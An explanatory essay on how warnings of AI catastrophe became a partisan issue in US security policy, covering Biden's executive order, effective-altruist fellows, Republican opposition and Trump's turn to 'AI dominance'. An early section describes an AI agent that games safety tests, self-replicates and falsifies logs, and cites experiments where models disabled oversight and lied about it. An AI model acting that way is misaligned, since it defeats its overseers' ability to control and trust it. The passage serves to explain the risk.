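# AI safety as a partisan issue in US security policy, and what it costs officials to warn of AI catastrophe

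## AI catastrophe, the word "doomer" and the officials concerned

Between 2023 and 2026, the view that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe became a mark of political allegiance in Washington. Researchers had debated the danger for decades, mostly without public attention. President Biden's administration incorporated parts of the argument into its policies. President Trump's second administration, whose stated aim is "AI dominance" (an American lead over every rival), came to treat it as a belief held by its political opponents. The change affects people who work on national security, some of whom must decide whether to include such a danger in a memo, briefing or budget request when their superiors have taken sides.

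It is hard to establish how that decision can affect an official's career. There is little direct evidence about serving officials, and where someone did lose a job, more than one explanation often fits. They may have lost it because of what they said, because of an earlier employer, such as an AI company at odds with the White House, or because they had served under Biden. A career Army officer with no such employer and no Biden appointment needs to know whether officials are penalized for what they say alone.

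### Loss of control, AGI and the other risks

Loss of control means a scenario in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an advanced AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with advice from more than 30 countries and international bodies, adds that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, loss of control requires a system that is capable of undermining human control and tends to do so, and someone must have deployed it where it can do harm.

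Suppose a company gives an AI agent full access to its cloud computing accounts, with permission to rent servers and spend money. Training has left the agent with a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. It recognises safety tests and passes them. Once deployed, it copies itself to rented servers and falsifies the logs. An engineer notices and shuts down the original, but the copies keep running.

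Parts of this story have happened on a small scale in experiments. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. When experimenters told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Even so, Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems could not cause a loss of control, because they failed at long tasks and at obstacles such as identity checks.

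That judgement is dated, since it rests on research published before December 2025. By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy and cyber capability within a year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, repeats the verdict that capabilities remain insufficient, but takes it from the February survey. The Consensus also uses the term more broadly, to include the possibilities that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system or that AI might gradually accumulate economic and governmental influence with no single moment of escape. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in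 time.

AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". To illustrate it, he asks readers of his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* to imagine they are national security advisors when 50 million people appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. He supposes that a competent official's report would call this "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century".

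AGI is distinct from catastrophe in this picture, since the geniuses might be perfectly obedient, and then the worry is who commands them. An official can therefore raise AGI as a question about the balance of power with China without mentioning machines escaping control. Political opponents have not always made this distinction. In 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the "notion of imminent AGI" as a harmful distraction, in a remark quoted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

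Misuse is a different danger, in which the system follows instructions and a person is responsible for the harm. For example, a terrorist asks a model for help with a pathogen, or a hostile state uses one to break into a power grid. Bias and misinformation are another category, which includes a hiring tool that marks down one group of applicants or a chatbot that spreads a false story about an election. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias from their 2026 edition to focus on risks from the most advanced AI capabilities, but kept manipulation by AI-generated content.

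The Trump administration has treated these dangers differently. Misuse fits the work that security agencies already do against hackers and weapons programmes, and it still gets a hearing. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 responds to national security concerns about the most powerful models and provides for security analysis before general release. Bias and misinformation fared badly from the start. In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the administration told the federal standards institute to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. On AI taking over, Trump said in September 2026 that "the whole thing is a hoax", as Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. An official who warns about a model's skill at hacking therefore gets a better hearing than one who warns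 about the same model's resistance to shutdown. Axios notes that people use the word "doom" for both kinds of danger, which blurs the distinction.

### Who counts as a doomer

"Doomer" is older than the AI debate. The etymologist Barry Popik found one example from 1979, but he traces the word's spread to a message board about peak oil. By February 2005, members were using it for someone who expected the depletion of petroleum to cause a recession or depression. Climate pessimists later adopted the word, and in 2018 an internet meme applied it to a type of young man who has stopped trying. By the time people used it in the AI debate, it already suggested a gloomy temperament, which is a large part of why it works as an insult.

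"Doomer" was being used this way in print by the autumn of 2023. A week after Biden signed an executive order on AI, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* conceded that the doomers might have reached their conclusions in good faith, but argued that people with other intentions were exploiting them.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's chief adviser on AI, later used the word more specifically. "The Doomer narratives were wrong", he wrote in August 2025. Lichtenberg reported in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025) that Sacks meant the prediction that one leading model would rapidly improve itself into AGI and leave every competitor behind. Sacks instead saw several companies' models bunched close together. (He would also speak of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".) His argument is about how and how soon AGI might arrive, but many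 of the people under attack say their case never depended on an early date. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell told Obsolete that it "isn't about imminence".

People other than conservatives also use the word "doomer". In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), who are critics of the AI industry, argue that doomers and boosters share the industry's central delusion, that autonomous and powerful AI is inevitable. Amodei, an AI executive whom the administration's supporters count among the doomers, uses the word to distance himself from others. He tells readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he means both believing that doom is certain and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. This annoyed the AI blogger Zvi, who accused Amodei in *On The Adolescence of Technology* of "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly".

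Most people called doomers would rather say they work on AI safety. Taken literally, the label is inaccurate, because a doomer expects doom and the best-known figures in the debate mostly put the chance below 50%. Researchers call this estimate "p(doom)", for the probability of doom. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade. Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Elon Musk, a major donor to Trump's 2024 campaign, has gone as high as 20%, so a person's estimate alone doesn't predict whether a Republican White House would like him. Axios reports that inside an AI lab, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but that doesn't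 make the risk small.

*Some reasons to not say Doomer*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, also objects that the label turns a conclusion someone holds "given the arguments and evidence" into a fixed property of the person. This objection applies more directly to officials. An analyst can revise an estimate when new evidence comes in, but a reputation as a doomer is harder to shed because colleagues can read the revision as a tactic.

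### Effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) dates it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Early causes included malaria and farm animals. Part of the movement then came to prioritize protecting future generations from catastrophe, and AI was an obvious possible cause. Open Philanthropy, a funder tied to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to Scribner. Many adherents took safety jobs at the leading AI companies. The movement's reputation suffered when its most famous donor, the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried,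 was convicted of fraud. Its politics also made it an easy target for Republicans, since 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey of the movement leaned left.

Working on AI safety does not make someone an effective altruist. Neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as one, though they are among the most prominent people whom critics connect with the movement. "I don't identify with that terminology", Daniela told *Wired*, comparing the case to people who overlap with a political ideology without having a political affiliation. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, another post on the effective altruists' own forum, objects that Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's best-known philanthropies and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Anthropic drew early staff and funders from the movement, even though its leaders decline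 the name. A hostile reader who sees a year at Anthropic on a government employee's CV may therefore assume that the employee shares the company's beliefs about AI and belongs to the movement.

### How a view acquires a party

Partisan coding is the process by which people come to see a view as a sign of belonging to one political camp. It begins when political leaders take positions, from which their followers infer which side the view belongs to. The followers then treat anyone who voices it as belonging to that side, whatever the speaker's own politics.

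John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) argues that most people have no time to study most issues, so they form opinions from what politicians and commentators tell them, accepting the messages that suit their existing loyalties. Attentive citizens of both parties move together when leaders agree, but divide the most when leaders disagree, because they are the ones who hear the messages. If this holds inside government, officials who follow politics for a living should quickly learn which party a view is associated with.

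Geoffrey Cohen tested the effect of party cues in *Party over Policy* (2003) by showing liberal and conservative students either a generous or a harsh welfare proposal. Without a party endorsement, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen added an endorsement, students followed their own party, even when its position conflicted with their ideology. They also tended to attribute their choice to the proposal's content.

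*Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), by Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood, tested the last step, the judging of people. They asked Americans to choose between two scholarship applicants, whose party showed only in a line about leading a club of young Democrats or young Republicans. Roughly four partisans in five chose the applicant from their own party, and the preference held when the other applicant had a better academic record. This is close to a hiring decision, but warning about AI does not openly declare a party allegiance as leading a party's youth club does. These experiments used students and members of the public, so they make a penalty for officials plausible without showing that one exists.

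Disagreements over AI risk at first divided the AI world rather than Democrats and Republicans. *AI Risks*, published on Schneier on Security in October 2023, described a field of "deeply divided factions", some worried about the far future, some about chatbots and deepfakes already in use, and some motivated by revenue. Amodei (2026) writes that sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 had made a backlash inevitable, and that it was clear at the time that the issue would become "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked". He puts much of the blame on the most vocal people, but the theory of cues suggests that the politicians who responded to them were at least as responsible.

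Opinion on AI catastrophe has not finished sorting along political lines. On 14 September 2026, two left-wing American publications ran opposing articles on it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained in The Intercept that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, urged readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites from the same month, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, too many for the belief to belong to one party. Holding a view can still hurt an official's career long before the public divides over it, because the official's prospects depend on which political side a few superiors associate it with.

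### The officials

Those superiors differ by type of job. Political appointees come in with an administration and normally leave with it. The White House can dismiss them at will and decides whether they get another post, though senior posts require Senate confirmation.

Career officials are civil servants hired on merit and expected to serve under successive administrations. Their managers decide on promotions, and the law limits the role of politics in those decisions, but the most senior managers are usually political appointees.

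Much of the government's AI expertise comes from people on loan or on fellowships. A university or nonprofit can lend an employee to an agency for a couple of years, and some foundations pay for fellows to work in agencies or in Congress. The host office decides whether to extend the stay or offer a permanent job. Otherwise, their next job depends on their home institution or another outside employer. These people are the easiest to judge by association, because their paperwork shows who lent or paid for them.

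Intelligence analysts are mostly career staff too, and managers inside their agencies decide their next assignment. An analyst who loses their security clearance can no longer do the job.

Promotion boards of more senior officers review military officers' records and recommend whom to promote. Their recommendations go through the civilian leadership to the president and, for the middle and higher ranks, to the Senate. For three- and four-star posts, the president chooses whom to nominate, usually on the defense secretary's advice. A major who writes a paper on loss of control of AI is therefore writing mainly for other officers, while a general who makes the same argument has to satisfy politicians.

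## The Biden years: disputes over effective altruists in government

Effective altruists in government had critics well before Trump returned to office. In 2023 and 2024, journalists questioned who was paying them, government scientists reportedly threatened to resign over one appointment, and a Republican senator opened an inquiry. Critics on the left complained separately that talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming. Most of these critics objected to money, connections or priorities, and said little about whether people could lose control of AI.

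### Who paid the fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into how to regulate AI. Each of his three lieutenants on the subject had one of these fellows, including two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat working on a licensing plan for AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. This was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the salaries of people they place in government.

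Politico documented the fellows' placements and funding, and inferred that they were tied to a "powerful influence network" that was pushing Washington towards long-term risks. The influence is harder to establish than the placements and funding, because it depends on what a fellow wrote and what the office would have done without one. Critics told Politico that the focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from rules that would restrain tech companies sooner. Lazzaro went on to call the influence covert, and compared it with the nearly $69 million that five large tech companies spent on federal lobbying in 2022.

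The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit. That November, its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and paid for its 2022 class, which cost $2,869,940 according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. But Zwetsloot said he had run the programme independently, and that Horizon turned away donors who seemed to want a particular policy outcome. Horizon took no policy positions and left the agenda to the fellows and their hosts. One fellow's work, helping to run the government's free COVID test programme, was unrelated to AI catastrophe.

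This answers the charge that Open Philanthropy gave the fellows instructions. But a funder doesn't need to give instructions if the people it pays already share its concerns, and the evidence on whether the fellows did is mixed. A source close to Horizon said that the fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight still saw a conflict of interest in letting fellows work on policies that mattered to their funder. The same objection would apply to a fellow whom an oil company paid to work on drilling rules, and it doesn't depend on whether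 AI is dangerous.

Reporters later raised similar questions about Ben Buchanan, a senior White House adviser. Jason Matheny, who held several posts in the Biden White House, used the same 1970 law to bring him in from a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded. The think tank got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites government records showing that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan replied that he had complied with every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the law to hire AI experts too.

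The story soon became partisan. When the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, summarized Politico's report, it called Open Philanthropy a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organization. Readers who learned of the fellows from that summary were unlikely to guess that Republican senators had taken them on.

### Paul Christiano and the standards institute

The next dispute was inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency with a reputation for careful measurement, which housed the new US AI Safety Institute. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign if Paul Christiano got a senior, non-political post there.

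At OpenAI, Christiano pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. He was also known for putting the chance of doom at 50%. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described this as a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity, but in a social media post that the article reproduced, the estimate applied only once AI systems reached human-level intelligence.

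The evidence for a staff revolt is weak. VentureBeat cited "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", all anonymous, and didn't say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. According to the report, employees feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism (the view that prioritizes humanity's long-term future) could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that managers had rushed the hiring through in secret. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, reportedly chose him.

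Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only outside expert VentureBeat quoted by name, mostly defended the choice of Christiano. He called him "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that Biden had assigned to the institute, and said the president's deadlines required fast hiring. But he understood why NIST scientists might be apprehensive, because their research was "highly grounded" and they were now being asked to evaluate "hypothetical risks". A scientist could share that worry without having any view on effective altruism. NIST's AI safety plans had also drawn criticism from both parties. In December 2023, a letter from Republicans and Democrats on the House Science Committee criticised the agency for planning AI safety grants without announcing a competition. The letter concerned a possible grant to the RAND Corporation,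 a think tank that had received money from Open Philanthropy.

Despite the reported staff objections, Raimondo went ahead with Christiano's appointment. *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion* records that the Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at the institute in April 2024, in an announcement that emphasized his work at OpenAI and his degrees. By then, accounts of the objections had changed. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* carried an account in which staff had objected "seemingly because of" his doomer views, while the original report had mainly cited his association with a movement, along with the hurried process. If the sources were right, the case is better evidence of suspicion about an official's connections than of a penalty for predicting catastrophe.

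### The distraction objection

Some of Christiano's critics thought that effective altruists worried about the wrong harms. Vice President Kamala Harris expressed a mild version of this view in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined an international summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence and said that they demanded global action. When a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his health plan, she then asked, is that not "existential for him"? She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She proposed that AI safety should cover all of these risks.

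Both of Harris's examples of a threat to humanity were cases of misuse. She didn't mention a system that escapes human control. An official who worked on that problem could cite her phrase "threats to humanity as a whole" for support, but little else in the speech.

Others on the left think the warnings help the industry. Lennard called them a "highly convenient way" for executives to avoid known harms. She found it suspicious that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, when opposition to data centers and AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum. She also pointed out that those who profit from investment in AI are likely to profit from investment in AI safety.

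*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection into steps and questions each one. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper suggests that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the fear. Even if the talk did attract money, that wouldn't show that anyone neglected present harms as a result. The paper concedes that executives can distract from those harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

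In an experiment, Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that reports the result, says it counts against the idea that existential risk distracts individuals from current harms, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. This gap is serious for government, since an agency with money for one more hire has to choose which harms that person will work on. The distraction objection is therefore weak as a claim about what people care about, but more plausible as a claim about budgets. Biden had just avoided the choice in presidential policy by covering both kinds of harm in one order.

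### What Biden's order required

Biden signed the order two days before Harris spoke. The order addressed loss of control in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks are making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

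The order required the commerce secretary to collect reports from any company developing such a model or planning to. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training from attack, who held the model's weights, and how they guarded those weights.

Companies also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do harm. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a system could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or influence events, and on the possibility of "self-replication or propagation". The last item corresponds to the step in a loss-of-control scenario where a model copies itself to other machines.

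Until officials set better criteria, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that capacity, running at full speed, would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

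These provisions did not require a licence or let the government stop a release. A company could report that its model had helped testers design a pathogen and still sell it. Other parts of the order were much broader. They set out principles on workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights, and the opening paragraph named discrimination, bias and disinformation among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could worsen.

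### Why Republicans opposed it

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the most detailed Republican attack. In 2024 he wrote to four agencies about staff on loan from outside organizations. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* quotes him naming Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy, as a leader of the "Effective Altruism" movement. Cruz claimed that large AI companies were shaping policy from the inside to hold back competitors. He later asked the attorney general to investigate whether foreign groups, including the British nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as foreign agents, according to the committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*.

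In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, by then the head of RAND, Cruz combined these complaints with an older one, presenting the order as a continuation of what he called the administration's censorship of social media. He also mocked NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards". He cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section containing the reporting rules. A RAND spokesperson had described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, also lists $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023 and Matheny's connection to the trust that oversees Anthropic. Cruz had grounds for asking who drafted the order, but his claim that it was a plan to decide what Americans could see has much less support in the reporting rules, which concern training,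 security and test results. He never argued that models could not evade human control.

Some safety advocates came to blame their own side's strategy for Republican opposition. They argue that Republicans had no fixed position on AI catastrophe until advocates took technical proposals to the Biden administration, and that once a Democratic president had adopted a few of them, Republicans had a reason to reject the rest. They also argue that Biden's executive order was not worth it, because the reports it required would reduce the danger only slightly, and anything stronger needed a Congress that the order had helped to divide. Other advocates reply that few people expected Congress to act soon, and that the order made safety testing a normal thing to ask of companies.

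*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay from the Center for AI Policy, which drafted a model bill on AI safety, calls partisan polarization "a real concern" but argues that it can be avoided. It recommends endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties, hiring staff from both, and, at work, avoiding comparisons to global warming and COVID. In the author's experience, about four hours of training per person would be enough. The advice about sponsors cannot be applied to an executive order, which only the president signs.

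Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thought the mistake was in the order's content. Just after the 2024 election, he argued in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that the Biden administration treated every problem as a chance to advance all its other priorities. NIST's guidance on AI risk, for example, advised companies to consult environmental groups and weigh equity and "the planet" before using AI. He also cited Harris's use of "existential" for deepfakes and facial recognition. He thought this approach had already turned many Republicans against AI safety, so much that some wanted to close the AI Safety Institute. Ball thought a Republican administration might study catastrophic risk more seriously if someone separated it from these other issues. Cruz's letters fit this explanation well, since censorship and "woke" standards were among his main complaints.

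The rival explanation is that the industry opposed regulation and Republicans followed. There was organised opposition, and Cruz cited a Politico article on the campaign to take down the order in one of his agency letters, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. He also complained that the order would protect "powerful and established AI companies", a natural argument for their smaller competitors. But a single industry position is hard to identify, because Cruz was accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of benefiting from rules that other companies opposed.

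Events in 2026 offer a rough test of whether Republicans objected mainly to Biden's authorship or whether the industry was decisive. If authorship was the main objection, similar measures should have become acceptable once Trump proposed them. If the industry was decisive, its lobbying should have stopped them under any president. According to Fortune (2026), the administration was close in May to adopting many Biden-era policies. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump then backed away from signing an order after lobbying in which Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks played key roles. Less than two weeks later, he signed one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's, which Trump had rescinded on his first day back in office.

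Industry pressure could evidently delay a Republican president when no Democratic policy was at stake, but it couldn't stop him. That somewhat favours the advocates' explanation. The two cases are hard to compare, though, because Trump's order made oversight of models voluntary where Biden's had required reports, and AI had become much more capable in the meantime, which may have changed minds in both parties. Most likely, companies and investors supplied some of the arguments against Biden's order in 2023 and 2024, and Republicans had reasons to take them up because the order came from a Democrat and included a civil rights agenda.

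### What an official could gain or lose

Under Biden, an official who wanted to raise loss of control could cite the president's order. An analyst at the Commerce Department, for example, could propose a test for self-replication and point to the order's request that companies report such results. The government was also hiring, and by April 2024 the White House had announced about 150 hires into AI roles across the government. Christiano's publicly known estimate of 50% did not bar him from a senior technical post, at least when the commerce secretary wanted him there.

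The risks fell mainly on people with outside connections. Newspapers might write about the donors to a fellow's employer, and scientists who doubted that anyone could measure a hypothetical danger might distrust a new recruit. Cruz added the prospect of a congressional inquiry when he asked the four agencies about people they had brought in to carry out the order, and asked RAND to identify everyone there who had worked on it. As a member of the minority party, he had limited power to compel answers, but a later administration could use such a list.

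A career official with no link to Open Philanthropy or an AI company had less to fear. These disputes did not lead to any named official losing a post in 2023 or 2024 for warning about losing control of AI. A career official might still have hesitated to give that warning, because colleagues who cared most about bias could regard the subject as a distraction, but this is an inference from the public argument, not a recorded case.

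Most of Biden's senior AI staff found work at universities and think tanks after he left office, and some joined the AI industry, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI policy team*. Those who stayed at the AI Safety Institute were at greater risk of losing their jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that most of them were still on probation in February 2025, when the new administration was preparing layoffs. Probationary federal employees have weaker protection against dismissal, so these staff were vulnerable because they had been hired recently, regardless of what they had said about AI.

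## The 2025 turn to AI dominance

Trump first promised to cancel Biden's order in December 2023, soon after Biden signed it. At a rally in Iowa, according to The Washington Times (2024), he paired that promise with one to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". The order's reporting rules had nothing to do with what citizens could post. But linking the order to censorship gave his supporters a reason to dislike it without considering whether machines could escape human control, and Trump and his officials kept making that link over the next eighteen months.

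### From the platform to the repeal

The Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform that July. The platform had two sentences on AI, between a paragraph on cryptocurrency and one on space. In the first, the party promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", which it said "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In the second, it supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Neither sentence mentioned any danger from AI itself.

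There was little public pressure for this. Fortune (2024) observed the same month that AI was not yet a top concern for American voters. Leaders took sides first, which fits Zaller's account of public opinion.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled it along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda. In the opening section, Trump criticised the previous administration over diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but gave no reason that concerned AI. An official who had relied on Biden's order to justify a test for self-replication lost that justification without any explanation of what was wrong with the test.

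Trump also told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. The review covered Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI, which told defense and intelligence agencies how to adopt the technology and made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing.

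The replacement order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", followed three days later. In the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He also wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", though it does include the word "Safe" in the title of the Biden order that Trump had just revoked.

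The order set up a procedure for undoing Biden's policies. Trump's science adviser, his national security adviser and his special adviser for AI and crypto, David Sacks, were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any action that was, or might be, inconsistent with US dominance in AI or an obstacle to it. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, granting every exemption the law allowed until they could do so. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the three advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

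Work on loss of control could survive this review, but its defenders would have to show that it did not hold back American companies. An action that merely might be inconsistent with dominance was already a candidate for removal.

Agencies apparently stopped work on Biden's AI policies without waiting for the review. Eric Gastfriend, who ran the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that they froze it as soon as Trump repealed the order. He is an advocate and was describing agencies from outside, so this is not strong evidence. But the reaction would be unsurprising, because a career manager who doesn't know which projects the new leadership will tolerate can avoid trouble by stopping all of them.

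Fortune also connected the new order's language with Elon Musk, who had been warning about "woke AI" that reflects liberal biases. Musk worries about catastrophe too, but the order includes only his concern about bias.

### Vance in Paris

The international summit that Harris attended in 2023 had "safety" in its title. Vice President JD Vance spoke at its successor in Paris on 11 February 2025 and began by telling the audience, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety". He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

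Vance said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the administration would make sure workers benefited. In his most quoted line, he said that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". He went on to say that countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories.

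He did argue for distrusting safety rules, saying that the people who demand regulation most aggressively are very often those "who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". When a huge company asks for safety regulation, he said, politicians should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. The question is sensible, and Cruz had asked a version of it in 2024. But the answer doesn't settle whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs.

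Vance then went straight from safety rules to "social agendas", giving the example of an image generator that had depicted George Washington as black. A listener could easily conclude that the same people were behind both the safety rules and the image, as parts of one programme. He had already attacked European rules that require tech companies to police "so-called misinformation".

Vance's speech did mention dangers. He said authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and that the administration would stop them. Near the end he described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI to weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty in the right ones. The comparison covers misuse but not loss of control, because a sabre can't act without a person using it.

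He added one qualification in his closing remarks. His argument did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", he said, "but focus matters". An official could cite this remark to justify continuing to work on safety, though a superior could also cite the need for "focus" as a reason to stop that work.

Vance also refused to sign the summit's final statement, as Deseret News (2025) reported. Britain did not sign it either. The statement was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, so the refusal is poor evidence of what the administration thought about loss of control.

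Democrats had done some of the bundling themselves, grouping catastrophic risk with other AI issues in Biden's order and Harris's London speech. Trump and Vance rejected the whole package. Neither argued, in Trump's orders or Vance's speech, that a model could not evade human control. They did not need to, because rejecting the package also removed the provisions on that danger.

This put officials in an awkward position. Suppose an analyst asked in February 2025 to keep collecting companies' reports on AI self-replication. The legal basis for those reports was Biden's executive order, which the Republican platform had described as radical and left-wing. A new supervisor who knew the order only from that description would see this as a request to keep a Biden policy, regardless of the analyst's views on diversity or misinformation.

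### The AI Safety Institute loses its name

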